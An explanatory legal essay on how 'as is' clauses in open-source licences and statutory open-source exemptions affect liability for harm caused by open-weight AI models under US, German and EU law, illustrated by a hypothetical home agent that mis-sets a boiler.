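# "As is" disclaimers and open-source exemptions in AI liability law

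## What an "as is" clause says and which liability rules it meets

People who give software away usually publish it under an open-source licence, a standard text that lets anyone use, study, change and share it for any purpose. These licences typically contain an "as is" clause, in which the publisher (the person or body that first releases the software) promises nothing about how the software works and declines to pay if it causes harm. The wording dates back to the early 1980s, when it appeared with programs that moved files between university computers. Publishers of AI models now attach it to systems that can operate household devices and spend money. Whether the clause protects them depends on which legal rule the injured person relies on, and can also depend on whether a legislature has written an exemption, a statutory rule that frees some software or publishers from a duty or liability.

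### The clause, phrase by phrase

The MIT License, the most popular open-source licence, is 171 words long. *The MIT License, Line by Line* (Mitchell, 2016) explains every word from the standpoint of an American licensing lawyer. The "as is" clause is the last paragraph of the standard text (Open Source Initiative, *The MIT License*) and consists of two sentences with different functions.

The opening sentence disclaims warranties by stating that the software comes "as is", "without warranty of any kind, express or implied". A warranty is a promise about quality. An express warranty is one the publisher makes, for example in a manual, while an implied warranty is one that sales law adds to a deal unless the parties opt out. The sentence then names the implied warranties that worry publishers most. "Merchantability" means that goods are of at least average quality and fit for their ordinary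 purposes. "Fitness for a particular purpose" applies when a seller knows that the buyer is relying on the seller to supply something for a specific job. "Noninfringement" means that the goods do not infringe anyone else's copyright or patents.

The other sentence is the limitation of liability. "In no event shall the authors or copyright holders be liable" sets the sum payable at zero. Commercial software licences usually cap liability too, but Mitchell notes that the cap is often a multiple of the fees paid over the previous twelve months. The words "whether in an action of contract, tort or otherwise" list the kinds of lawsuit the sentence is meant to stop. Tort is the body of law on wrongs between people who may have no contract with each other. The word matters because courts sometimes read a clause that omits it as covering only contract claims. The closing words, "arising from, out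 of or in connection with", extend the limitation to any suit related to the software. Mitchell attributes the triple wording to drafters' anxiety.

An "as is" disclaimer only removes promises about the software. A negligence claim doesn't depend on a promise, so a publisher who included the disclaimer without a limitation of liability could still owe damages for careless work. The two are easy to confuse because programmers rarely see one without the other.

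Two other licences have more detailed terms. *Apache License 2.0*, a 2004 text in SPDX's public catalogue of standard licences, makes the user "solely responsible" for deciding whether the software suits their purpose. Its limitation of liability explicitly covers negligence and applies even if someone had warned the contributor that damage was possible. The limitation does not apply where "applicable law" requires otherwise, and the licence gives deliberate and grossly negligent acts as examples.

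The GNU General Public License version 3 (GPL) is a "copyleft" licence, which means that anyone who passes on a modified version must keep it under the same terms. It makes the user pay for repairs, excludes liability for damages such as loss of data, and extends this protection to anyone who modifies or redistributes the program as the licence permits. If local law does not allow the clause to be enforced as written, courts are to apply whatever local rule comes closest to "an absolute waiver of all civil liability".

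### Where the wording came from

Around the start of 1984, Jerome Saltzer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) was giving away PC/IP, a set of programs that connected the IBM PC to a network. In *Progress*, a memo evidently misdated 1983, Saltzer (1983) announced that anyone could copy, change and redistribute the programs if they credited MIT, asking for "publicity rather than royalties". He also warned that "we are not a software house", so recipients got no customer support and no guarantee that the programs worked.

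*TCP/IP for IBM PC*, a post by Brian Kantor (1984) on Usenet, an early discussion network, reproduces the legal notice that came with the programs. In the notice, MIT "makes no representations about the suitability of this software for any purpose" and supplies the software "as is". The notice only disclaims warranties and does not limit liability. Saltzer sent people who needed help to 3Com and Proteon, two hardware companies that distributed the same programs and could support them.

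The X Window System, graphical display software from MIT, acquired a similar text in 1985. In Haff's *The mysterious history of the MIT License*, Jim Gettys, one of the system's developers, recalls that the team asked MIT's lawyers for a specific licence, rather than having MIT give up its copyright, because IBM would not use code without one. The wording changed over the following years. The modern version, with both halves of the clause, appeared in about 1998 with a small library called Expat, and the Open Source Initiative approved it in 1999.

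The reason for these disclaimers has changed less than their wording. The preamble in SPDX's *GNU General Public License v2.0 only* gives "each author's protection and ours" as the reason for offering no warranty. A seller can include the expected cost of claims in the price, but someone who charges nothing cannot, and one large judgment would be a strong reason to stop publishing.

The licences accordingly tie responsibility to payment. Apache 2.0 lets a redistributor charge for a warranty, but only on its own behalf, and only if it protects the other contributors from any resulting claims. The GPL's instruction to judges does not apply where a warranty accompanies a copy "in return for a fee". Saltzer had roughly this arrangement with 3Com, in which the author gives no warranty and anyone who wants one buys it from somebody else. Much of the difficulty with AI models comes from cases where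 a person has paid somebody and it is unclear how far back along the supply chain responsibility should extend.

### Four routes from harm to a bill

A publisher who breaks a promise owes damages for breach of contract, which can be large. Rosen's *Allocation of the Risks* gives the example of a licensor who warrants having the rights to a program but does not have them. The licensee may recover the lost value of the software and, in appropriate situations, consequential losses. The disclaimer of warranty is meant to prevent such claims. Lawyers debate whether a public licence is a contract, and the GPL explicitly allows people to run a copy without accepting the licence.

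Fault liability does not depend on a promise. The claimant has to prove that the publisher acted carelessly (negligence, the usual form) or with intent, and that this caused the harm. The claimant can be a stranger to the publisher, such as a house guest scalded by a badly set boiler. Apache 2.0 and the GPL limit what a contributor owes "to You", and Apache 2.0 defines "You" as someone exercising the licence's permissions. The guest exercises none of them, so the Apache limit does not cover the guest's claim.

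Under strict liability, a producer must pay if the claimant shows that its product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, even if the producer was diligent and tested the product thoroughly. Lawmakers developed the rule for factory goods, reasoning that a manufacturer can insure itself and spread the cost across its customers. That reasoning applies fairly well to a software company but poorly to a volunteer. This became a pressing issue for open-source authors when the European Union (EU) included software in its revised product liability directive of 2024.

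A regulator's fine does not go to a victim, and the regulator can impose it even when there is no victim. A publisher that withholds documentation required by statute can owe a fine before anybody has run the model. An "as is" clause does not protect the publisher from the fine, because the clause is an arrangement between the publisher and the people who take the software, and does not include the regulator.

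### A disclaimer is not an exemption

People use "open-source exemption" loosely, sometimes for the clause in the licence and sometimes for quite different rules in statutes. The differences decide cases.

A publisher writes an "as is" clause, and at best it limits claims by people who took the software on those terms. A legislature creates an exemption from liability, which removes a particular kind of claim no matter who brings it, even an injured guest who never agreed to the publisher's terms. The exemption doesn't remove other kinds of claims, so a statute that exempts unpaid publishers from strict liability may leave a negligence suit unaffected.

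An exemption from regulatory duties limits what a publisher must do for authorities or other businesses, but does not affect its liability to pay compensation. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes one such exemption in the EU's AI Act. The Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into many systems, to give technical documentation to businesses that build on them. This duty generally does not apply to models released under a free and open-source licence, a phrase for which the Act sets its own conditions. It still applies to models with "systemic risk", the label for the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

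Volunteers who qualify for this exemption have less paperwork, but the exemption is not a defence to a damages claim if their model injures somebody. Conversely, a large company that qualifies for no exemption may still have an effective disclaimer against a business customer that accepted its licence.

### What changes when the software is an AI model

An ordinary open-source program comes as source code, which a competent programmer can read and repair. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many supposedly open releases include the weights but not the training data or the full code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. "Open-weight" is the more exact term for a model whose trained parameters anyone can download, whatever the licence allows them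 to do next. Leaving the recipient to deal with faults, as an "as is" clause does, is somewhat harder to justify for such a model. Saltzer addressed his warning to organisations "prepared to cope with system-installation problems by themselves", and a capable recipient could at least open the files and look for the fault. Nobody can tell that a model will mishandle a boiler by reading its billions of weights.

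*The Open Source Definition* (Perens, 1999) forbids open-source licences from restricting fields of use, so the same program must be available to an abortion clinic and to an anti-abortion group. Perens recalls a University of California licence that barred the South African police from using a circuit-design program, a term that still bound users after apartheid ended.

Many AI developers want such restrictions, so they write custom licences that prohibit certain uses. These licences can borrow most of their text from an open-source licence. Liquid AI's *LFM License*, for example, is based on the Apache 2.0 text but adds a limit on commercial use. The effectiveness of these limits is doubtful. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Meta's open-weight models were used in Chinese military work despite an explicit ban.

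Chae and colleagues counted the licences of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main public repository for open models, as of 11 January 2026. Permissive open-source licences (those without copyleft terms) covered 61.4% of them, with 223 models under Apache 2.0 and 63 under MIT. Another 17.8% had custom licences that included use limits, and Google's Gemma models, 3.4% of the sample, came with a separate policy on prohibited uses. More than half of the models therefore carry the "as is" clause from either Apache 2.0 or MIT, both of which predate modern AI.

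Alibaba's Qwen models make up 19.2% of the sample and mostly use Apache 2.0, but Alibaba also has a usage policy that the models' documentation never mentions. Another 15% of the models had no explicit licence, so many of their publishers presumably have no "as is" clause to rely on. These figures reflect what publishers choose, but not how many people each clause reaches, because they count models rather than users.

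People can also modify a model after its release. Retraining it on new data, known as fine-tuning, is cheap, and anyone can share the result. Fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's safety training, according to research that Özcan and colleagues cite, and standard evaluations often miss the change. The original publisher cannot recall copies already released.

The preamble to GPL version 2 states that recipients of a modified program should know they do not have the original, so that problems introduced by others do not harm the original authors' reputations. When the program is a model that acts in someone's home, confusion about who introduced a fault becomes a dispute about who pays for the damage.

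### One accident, four publishers

Suppose a person living in an EU country uses a home-assistant agent, a program that carries out household tasks on its own initiative. The agent runs on an AI model whose publisher released the weights under an open-source licence with the usual "as is" clause. The agent sets the boiler incorrectly, and the user suffers injuries that cost 40,000 euros. The agent also destroys private files, which a specialist recovers for 3,000 euros, and sends 8,000 euros to the wrong account, bringing the total to 51,000 euros.

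The harm is the same in every variant. What changes is who published the model and who stood between the publisher and the user.

| Variant | Publisher of the model | How it reached the user |
|---|---|---|
| A | Unpaid volunteers | The user downloaded it from them directly |
| B | Unpaid volunteers | A company built the model into an app and sold the app |
| C | A company that gives the weights away and sells hosted access to the model | The user downloaded the free weights |
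| D | Unpaid volunteers | A small firm retrained the model and sold the result |

Saltzer's generation wrote the clause for the situation in variant A. In B, the user has paid an integrator, a business that builds someone else's model into its own product, and may never have heard of the volunteers. In C, the publisher charges nothing for the copy that did the damage but makes money from the same model elsewhere, so it is hard to say whether the publisher resembles the volunteers or an ordinary manufacturer. In D, the defect may have been in the volunteers' original weights, or the firm may have introduced it by retraining them, and the user would have difficulty finding out which.

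The losses differ in kind as well as in size. Courts compensate bodily injury much more readily than a purely financial loss such as the stray payment. Destroyed data falls somewhere between the two, and its treatment is unsettled. A user who wins a claim over the boiler could still fail to recover the 8,000 euros.

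## Checking whom an "as is" clause binds in contract law

An "as is" clause defeats a claim only if the claimant agreed to it, its wording meets any rules on form, the law lets it exclude the loss in question, and the contract can bind the claimant. American law is the natural place to start because American lawyers wrote the standard texts. European courts apply similar tests but often reach different results.

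### Whether a download makes a contract

The browser company Netscape gave away a program, SmartDownload, on a web page that asked visitors to review and agree to a licence. Visitors could see this request only by scrolling below the "Download" button. When users sued, alleging that the program spied on them, Netscape relied on an arbitration clause in the licence. In *Specht v. Netscape Communications Corporation* (2002), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied California contract law and refused to enforce the clause. It held that clicking a download button does not signal agreement to terms unless the page makes clear that it does. A reasonably prudent visitor to Netscape's page would not have known that the terms existed.

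The same people had also installed Netscape's browser, and they had to click "Yes" under the text of its licence before the installation could finish. Nobody disputed that they had agreed to that licence. A publisher can therefore get a contract with downloaders by making them accept the licence before they receive the files, as Meta has done with some of its Llama models. The typical open release is more like SmartDownload. The page names a licence, the text is in a separate file, and the download starts without the user having to accept it. Copies on other people's pages give even less notice. One plaintiff said he got SmartDownload from an unrelated site with no notice of the licence, and the court held that the clause did not bind him either.

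*Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) gives publishers better support. Robert Jacobsen led a group that wrote DecoderPro, free software for programming the chips in model locomotives, and published it under an open-source licence called the Artistic License. A competitor allegedly copied some of its files into a commercial product without including the authors' names or noting the changes. The trial court saw this as a breach of contract at most, but the Federal Circuit overturned that decision. The licence allowed copying "provided that" the copier met certain terms, and the Federal Circuit treated those terms as conditions of the permission, so anyone who ignored them infringed copyright.

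The court also rejected the idea that a free licence has no economic substance, because authors gain users, reputation and improvements from strangers. That helps a publisher who wants the licence to count as a contract, since American courts ordinarily enforce a promise only if the other side gives something in return (consideration).

The case helps less with an "as is" clause because the court did not rule on one. It concerned what a copier must do to keep the permission to copy. A user who sues over a scalding has stayed within that permission, so copyright gives the publisher no defence. The limitation of liability has to work as a contract term by which the user gives up a claim, so it matters whether the user assented to it. Chae and colleagues make a similar distinction for AI models. They argue that open-source licences are one-sided grants of permission and need no assent, whereas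 a separate policy that restricts users does need it. A waiver of damages seems more like such a restriction, and so seems to need assent too.

They also doubt that copyright protects model weights, because copyright requires a human author. If copyright does not protect the weights, a downloader needs no permission to copy them, and the publisher can no longer argue that the downloader must have accepted the licence to get permission.

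If a person has no contract with the publisher, the limitation of liability in an "as is" clause does not bind them, so they have not given up a negligence claim. The publisher does not need the warranty disclaimer against that person, because implied warranties arise from a contract. The text may still count as a warning, which can affect how much care the publisher owed.

Businesses are easier to bind than consumers. The Second Circuit distinguished an earlier case in which a company had collected data from a website every day, knowing the site's terms. A software firm that builds products on Apache-licensed models is in much the same position as that company.

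### Whether the wording is good enough

If there is a contract, American courts examine the form of the clause. The rules come from Article 2, on sales of goods, of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model statute that the states have enacted with variations. New York's version of section 2-316, in the New York State Senate's *Exclusion or Modification of Warranties* (2014), gives sellers two ways to remove implied warranties. A seller can name the warranties, in which case the text must mention merchantability and any written disclaimer must be conspicuous. Or the seller can use an expression such as "as is" or "with all faults", which removes all implied warranties of quality "unless the circumstances indicate otherwise". The MIT and Apache texts use both methods.

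The study outline *Sales and Leases* suggests that such circumstances might be a trade custom of repairing defective goods whatever the paperwork says, or perhaps a fraudulent statement by the seller. It adds that the code does not expressly require "as is" wording to be conspicuous, but many courts do.

Neither method cancels an express warranty. If a promise and a disclaimer cannot reasonably be read as consistent, the promise prevails under section 2-316. This is a risk for publishers of AI models, who often describe their models' abilities at length on the download page. If a seller states on that page that a home agent never sets water above a safe temperature, an "as is" clause in another file is unlikely to cancel the statement.

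The section also removes implied warranties for defects that an examination should have revealed, if the buyer examined the goods beforehand or refused to. This rule suits readable source code better than model weights, because an ordinary examination of the weights would not reveal a tendency to mishandle boilers, although a trial run might.

Drafters long treated capital letters as the safe choice, because the Uniform Commercial Code's definition of "conspicuous" gave capitals and contrasting type as examples. The 2022 amendments delete those examples, and judges must now decide whether, in all the circumstances, a reasonable person ought to have noticed the term. According to Morgan Lewis' *New York Enacts 2022 UCC Amendments Creating New Regime for Digital Assets* (2025), New York joined 32 other states and the District of Columbia in adopting the amendments, effective 3 June 2026.

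The official comment, reproduced in the Maine Legislature's *Committee Amendment to LD 91* (2024), explains how the new test works. Bold capitals may fail if the surrounding text is also in bold capitals. A term is more likely to pass at the start of a document, or near the place where the reader signals agreement, than in the middle of a long text. If the term is behind a link, it matters whether nearby wording draws attention to the link and explains its purpose. A disclaimer under the heading "Warranty" may fail because the heading is misleading. For standard forms, courts can consider the typical recipients, including their education and the devices they use.

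The "as is" clause in the MIT License, printed in capitals at the end of a very short text, should readily bind a programmer who opens the file. It is less likely to bind a home user who sees only the label "MIT" on a download page, since the label does not mention warranties.

All these rules assume a sale of goods, and a free download may be neither a sale nor goods. The Second Circuit thought it "not obvious" that Article 2 covers software downloaded from the internet, but did not decide the question because the rules on assent were the same either way. Hardwick (2004, *Washington University Law Quarterly*) found that some courts had treated software as goods, and discussed an approved amendment that would have excluded "information" from the definition of goods. No state enacted the amendment and its sponsors withdrew it in 2011, so it remains uncertain whether Article 2 covers downloaded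 software.

The requirement of a "sale" is a bigger obstacle to applying Article 2. The code defines a sale as the passing of title for a price, and a free licence involves neither. The implied warranty of merchantability also applies only to merchants who deal in that kind of goods. Volunteers who give a model away therefore probably owe no implied warranty under Article 2, whatever their licence says.

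The law treats a model differently when it is sold inside a product, such as a thermostat. The 2022 amendments to the Uniform Commercial Code cover such "hybrid" transactions, which a summary by the Washington State Legislature defines as a single deal combining a sale of goods with services or with a licence of other property. Article 2 can then apply to at least the goods part of the deal, and the company that sold the thermostat has to follow its rules on the form of disclaimers.

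### Which losses the clause can exclude

Assent to standard terms is weak evidence that anybody read them, so courts also examine what the terms do. The American Law Institute (ALI), a private body of judges, practising lawyers and professors, has restated the law of consumer contracts. Weise (2025), in *Restatement of the Law, Consumer Contracts*, notes that the ALI acknowledges in the restatement that its rules on assent may not protect consumers adequately.

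For sales of goods, the main control is section 2-719, set out in the New York State Senate's *Contractual Modification or Limitation of Remedy*. The parties may exclude consequential damages, which cover further losses caused by a defect, unless the exclusion is unconscionable, roughly meaning too one-sided for a court to enforce. An exclusion of damages for personal injury from consumer goods is "prima facie unconscionable", so the court presumes it invalid unless the seller shows otherwise. No such presumption applies to commercial losses. In the running example, the presumption would cover the 40,000 euros for injuries, provided that the agent counts as consumer goods. The stray payment of 8,000 euros does not fit neatly into either category, because it is a purely financial loss that was not suffered by a business.

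Under the official comments in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Contractual modification or limitation of remedy*, a sales contract must leave the buyer "at least a fair quantum of remedy". The MIT clause leaves none, which is hard to reconcile with that requirement in a paid sale. A note on the same page describes a case in which a pacemaker manufacturer failed to overcome the presumption.

Yet the same comments confirm that a seller may still disclaim all warranties under section 2-316. Without a warranty there can be no breach, so the rule against excluding damages does not apply. The warranty disclaimer and the damages exclusion in an "as is" clause therefore reinforce each other, and the presumption about personal injury is weaker than it first appears. Some states prevent this. Massachusetts, for example, does not enforce disclaimers of implied warranties in sales of consumer goods.

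Negligence claims come under the general law of contract, which limits what a person can sign away. The ALI's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* treats a term as unenforceable if it exempts a party from liability for harm caused intentionally or recklessly. New York's highest court reached a similar result for gross negligence in *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), where a fire-alarm monitoring company had disregarded signals from a burning skyscraper. Apache 2.0 states this limit, and a court would read the same limit into the MIT clause, which does not mention it.

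Many states allow liability for ordinary negligence to be waived if the wording is plain enough. In *Gross v. Sweet* (1979), the same New York court let an injured student sue a parachute school despite a signed release, because the release did not make clear that it covered the school's own carelessness. Apache 2.0 includes the word "negligence", whereas the MIT clause uses only "tort", so Apache is safer for a publisher where that rule applies. Strict liability for defective products has separate rules.

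### People who never took the software

Christopher Specht, a plaintiff in *Specht v. Netscape*, never downloaded SmartDownload. He ran a website and alleged that the program let Netscape see which files visitors downloaded from his site. Netscape argued that its licence bound him anyway, because the program made those downloads more likely to succeed and he might earn commissions from them. A contract can sometimes bind a person who never signed it, but only if that person benefits directly from it. The Second Circuit found Specht's supposed benefit much too remote.

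A house guest scalded by the boiler is even further removed from the licence than Specht was. Under the MIT clause, authors and copyright holders are "in no event" liable, and the clause does not name the people whose claims it excludes. This broad wording still does not bind the guest, because two parties cannot sign away a third person's rights.

It is harder to tell whether an "as is" clause binds members of the user's household. The court contrasted Specht with the owners of a racing yacht. It had earlier held those owners to an arbitration clause in a certificate they had not signed, because the certificate lowered their insurance costs and let them sail under the French flag. A publisher could argue that a spouse who gives the agent instructions every day benefits just as directly. The argument is weaker if the user never accepted the licence, because there is then no contract from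 which anyone could benefit.

### How American reformers treated free software

Two projects tried to write contract rules specifically for software, and both had to decide whether people who charge nothing should owe any warranty.

The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA) was a model statute meant to govern software transactions as Article 2 governs sales of goods. Only Maryland and Virginia adopted it. Consumer groups and many large software customers thought it favoured vendors too much, and its sponsors stopped promoting it in 2003. In 2002 its drafters added a section that removed the implied warranties of merchantability and noninfringement for free software. The section applied only if the licensor did not intend to profit from distributing the copy and did not generally act for commercial gain from controlling the program's use or from making, modifying or redistributing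 copies.

The American Law Institute's *Principles of the Law of Software Contracts* (2009), which courts may follow but no legislature has enacted, includes a warranty that no contract term can exclude. Under section 3.05(b), a supplier that receives payment for software warrants that the software contains no material hidden defects that the supplier knew of at the time of transfer. Microsoft and the Linux Foundation jointly asked the institute to delay approving the text.

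The warranty is modest because it covers only hidden defects that the supplier actually knew about. A supplier that carelessly overlooked a defect does not breach it, and a supplier that knew of one can comply by disclosing it. Because the warranty depends on payment, it does not bind unpaid volunteers, even those who knew about a dangerous fault and kept quiet, although they could still face a misrepresentation claim if they misled anyone.

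The two texts differ on how to treat a company that gives away weights and sells hosted access, as in variant C. The ALI's test is whether the supplier received payment for the software it transferred, so a free copy carries no warranty. UCITA's test also covers the licensor's business as a whole, so hosting revenue might count against the company. This broader test seems better suited to AI models, because the free copy is often part of a commercial strategy, but it is harder for a small publisher to apply with confidence.

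### German law: a gift with a void disclaimer

In Germany, the first check is again whether a contract exists. Kuschel and Haller (2024), in *Haftungsrisiken im Kontext von Open Source Hardware*, examine this question for open hardware designs, which anybody can download and build from. Much of their reasoning also applies to AI models. An upload counts as an offer only if people who see it may take it as a sign that the publisher wants to be legally bound. A free design for a keyring or a bottle opener normally doesn't meet this test, but a design for a cargo bike may, because a faulty bike can hurt somebody. The designer's lack of control over who downloads the plans weighs against finding a contract, and the designer can also state expressly that no contract is intended.

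An agent that controls a boiler is closer to the bike than to the keyring. The "as is" clause may be evidence that the publisher did not want to be bound, even if it fails to limit liability.

Whether a contract exists matters more in Germany than in the United States. A German contract claim covers purely financial loss, which the basic tort provision does not, and once the claimant shows a breach of duty, the defendant has to disprove fault.

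If there is a contract, German lawyers mostly regard a free release as a gift, according to *Verantwortung für Software und Inhalte*, a guide from the Prototype Fund, which funds open-source projects in Germany. Under the Civil Code, a donor is liable only for intent and gross negligence (section 521) and for defects the donor deliberately concealed (section 524). The Prototype Fund therefore advises publishers to describe the faults they know about.

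Kuschel and Haller are less sure that the arrangement is a gift. A gift must leave the donor permanently poorer, which is hard to say of someone who uploads a file and keeps it. A loan does not fit either, since nobody expects the file back. They would treat it as a contract of its own kind but still apply the lenient standard, because the publisher receives nothing in return and recipients can correct a faulty design themselves. The second reason is weaker for model weights.

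In 1984 Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied the gift standard to a farmer's claim over cattle harmed by potato pulp a food manufacturer had given him as free feed. The standard therefore covers damage a gift does to the recipient's other property as well as defects in the gift itself.

The "as is" clause adds very little to this protection. Under German law, section 309 no. 7 voids standard terms, meaning terms that one side drafts for many contracts, if they exclude liability for negligent injury to life, body or health, or for gross negligence. The MIT and GPL clauses exclude both. German courts strike out such a term and apply the statute instead of narrowing the term to what the law allows. The GPL's provision for applying the closest local equivalent to a full waiver is therefore unlikely to save its clause. Courts are also sceptical of phrases such as "unless required by applicable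 law" in consumer terms.

If the clause is void, the statute applies the gift standard instead, under which a volunteer is not liable in contract for ordinary carelessness. The volunteer is therefore nearly as safe as before. The main difference from the American position is that a German volunteer who hides a dangerous fault is liable to the recipient, whereas the ALI's warranty would not apply to somebody who took no payment.

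German law also lets some bystanders sue under the contract, though generally subject to its limits. As Kuschel and Haller note, a contract can protect people who foreseeably come into contact with the thing supplied, usually the recipient's close family or employees. A casual guest is unlikely to qualify and has to sue in tort.

### When the publisher is a business

Two EU directives set minimum rules for dealings between consumers and businesses, and both matter more to companies than to volunteers.

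The Unfair Terms Directive of 1993 applies to standard terms used by a seller or supplier acting in the course of a trade, business or profession. A term is unfair, and does not bind the consumer, if it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment contrary to good faith. The first example in the directive's annex of terms that may be unfair is one excluding liability for a consumer's death or injury resulting from the supplier's act or omission. In *Banco Español de Crédito* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that national judges may not rewrite an unfair term. The directive does not cover hobbyists, but the German rules on standard terms apply to anyone who imposes such terms, whether or not as a business.

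Under the Digital Content Directive (2019/770), a trader whose digital product falls short has to put it right, and failing that the consumer can reduce the price or end the contract. The trader cannot exclude these remedies. A general "as is" statement does not lower the required quality either. To lower it, the trader has to point out the specific characteristic that falls below the normal standard, and the consumer has to accept that deviation expressly and separately. National law still governs damages.

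The directive applies where the consumer pays a price. It also applies where the consumer provides personal data, unless the trader uses the data only to supply the product or to meet legal requirements. It excludes software under a free and open-source licence if the consumer pays no price and the trader uses any personal data only to improve the security, compatibility or interoperability of that specific software.

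The second condition is strict. A company that collects crash reports from a free home agent and uses them to fix a security flaw can satisfy it. If the company also uses the household's records to train its next model, it loses the exclusion, even though the download is free and the licence open. The exclusion only matters to publishers who collect some personal data and use it only for the permitted purposes, because a release with no price and no personal data would be outside the directive anyway.

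### Variants A and B

Suppose that the injured user lives in Germany and that German law governs the contracts.

In variant A, the user downloaded the model directly from volunteers. The risk of injury is a reason to find a contract, while the "as is" clause and the volunteers' lack of control over who downloads the model are reasons not to. Without a contract, the user has no contractual claim to any of the 51,000 euros. Even if there is a contract, the user recovers nothing for ordinary carelessness. But if the volunteers had seen the agent overheat boilers in their own tests and published it without a warning, a court could find gross negligence or deliberate concealment, and the user could in principle recover the whole sum, including the 8,000 euros. The Digital Content Directive does not help the user, because the volunteers are not traders and took neither money nor data.

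On the same facts, an American court would probably find no contract if the only sign of the terms was a licence file that the user never opened. The user then could not claim for breach of warranty, but would not have waived a negligence claim. If the user had clicked to accept the licence, its limitation of liability could well block a claim for ordinary negligence over the files and the payment. Whether the limitation also affected the injury claim would depend on the state.

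In variant B, the user bought an app from an integrator and has no contract with the volunteers, so the volunteers' "as is" clause does not affect the user's claims. The volunteers gave their work away, but the integrator charged for the app and therefore owes the user the remedies in the Digital Content Directive. It cannot avoid them by passing on the volunteers' clause.

Those remedies fix or refund the app but do not pay for the injuries. To recover the 51,000 euros, the user needs a claim for damages, which in German contract law depends on fault. The integrator has to show that it was not at fault, perhaps by proving that it tested the agent properly with boilers. Kuschel and Haller think a court could conceivably attribute a designer's fault to the manufacturer who sells the finished product, which would make that defence harder if the volunteers had been careless. The integrator's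 own standard terms cannot exclude liability for the negligent injury. They can limit liability for the files and the payment more freely, although German courts also reject terms that undermine a contract's essential duties.

If the integrator pays, it may try to recover the money from the volunteers. It copied and redistributed the model under the licence, so it can hardly claim not to have known the terms. Even if a German court struck out the clause, the gift standard would replace it. The integrator would then have no contractual claim against the volunteers unless they were grossly negligent or concealed the defect.

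## Deciding whether an open release falls under EU product liability

An "as is" clause is no defence to an EU product liability claim. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) imposes strict liability for defective products, and Article 15 bars contract terms that limit or exclude that liability towards an injured person. Publishers of open models therefore depend on the directive's scope for protection. It covers them only if they released a product in the course of a commercial activity, and late enough for the new rules to apply.

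### Whether model weights are a product

The directive covers all movable goods and expressly includes software. Its recitals, the numbered explanations that precede the binding articles, give AI systems as an example of software and treat software developers as manufacturers. The directive applies whether the user installs the software or accesses it over the internet.

Under Recital 13, information is not a product, and this excludes the content of an e-book and "the mere source code of software". A programmer who publishes source code for others to read and adapt is in roughly the same position as a textbook author. The comparison works less well for a language such as Python, where people read the same file that the computer runs.

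Recital 13 does not mention model weights. A publisher could argue that weights are information too, because they are a list of numbers that does nothing until another program loads it. Recital 16 gives this argument some support, since under it "digital files as such" are not products. Recital 13 also refers only to providers of AI systems within the meaning of the AI Act, which distinguishes a system from the model inside it.

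An injured user can answer that nobody reads weights for what they contain and that they are valuable only when run. Recital 13 brings software under strict liability because it can cause damage "through its execution", and a model that overheats a boiler causes damage that way. The directive also treats digital manufacturing files, such as designs for a 3D printer, as products because they control machines, even though such a file, like a set of weights, does nothing on its own. The publisher can reply that the legislature expressly named manufacturing files but not weights.

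Most releases include the code needed to run the model, so the user receives a working program, and the argument that the release is only information is weak. It is less certain that a file of weights alone counts as software. Courts could include it, because the directive doesn't define software. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the bill that carries the directive into German law, also leaves the term undefined and notes that this keeps it open to future technology.

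The question matters much less once a business builds the weights into an app. The app is plainly software, and the directive defines a component as "any item, whether tangible or intangible", that is integrated into a product or connected with it.

### Whether the licence is open enough

Article 2(2) excludes free and open-source software from the directive if it is "developed or supplied outside the course of a commercial activity". The article does not define open-source software, but recital 14 requires the source code to be open and the licence to give "anyone" the usual open-source freedoms, which users must be able to exercise "freely".

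The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences meet this description. Liquid AI's licence does not, because it limits commercial use and so some businesses are not free to run the model. A licence that prohibits certain uses is a closer case, since anyone may use the model, but not for every purpose. It probably fails too, because a user who must first check a list of purposes cannot "freely" use the software. A publisher might still argue that a list banning only what the law already forbids takes no freedom away.

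Chae and colleagues found that roughly a third of the most-downloaded models on Hugging Face have either a custom licence with use limits or no explicit licence, so the case for applying the open-source exclusion to these models is weak at best.

Even a model released under an Apache licence may not meet recital 14, which requires shared source code, because many publishers release only the weights. Recipients can run, retrain and pass on such a model, which covers most of the freedoms the recital lists, but they cannot study how the developer made it. A publisher might argue that the weights are the source code, since they are what people change when they adapt a model. That argument is hard to reconcile with treating the weights as executable software. If the weights are the program that runs, the training code, and perhaps the data, looks more like its source.

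A publisher whose licence fails the test may still fall outside the directive, because Article 2(1) covers only products placed on the market or put into service, and both terms require a commercial activity. A hobbyist who gives away a model under a restrictive licence is therefore outside the directive.

An open licence still helps a publisher with the burden of proof. Under Article 11(1)(a), a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that it did not place the product on the market, but Article 2(2) does not allocate the burden of proof. A publisher of open-source software can therefore at least argue that the claimant must show a commercial activity. Several statements in Recital 14 also favour open-source publishers, and a hobbyist with a restrictive licence cannot invoke them directly.

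### When one body develops the model and another supplies it

The European Commission's September 2022 proposal contained the open-source exclusion only in a recital, and recitals are not binding. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that nobody can rely on a preamble to depart from a law's provisions. A volunteer would therefore have had to rely mainly on the definition of "placing on the market".

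The European Parliament and Council moved the exclusion from a recital into Article 2(2). They kept the proposal's phrase "developed or supplied", and the "or" matters more now that it is in an article. They also added statements about contributors, public repositories and non-profit organisations to the recitals. Parliament adopted its position in March 2024, and the Council approved the text that October.

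If a company's paid staff develop a model and an independent foundation publishes it free of charge, a literal reading of Article 2(2) excludes the model from the directive, because either the development or the supply can be the part that takes place outside a commercial activity. But the same reading would also exclude a model that somebody trains as a hobby and then sells, even though under recital 14 the directive should apply to software supplied for a price.

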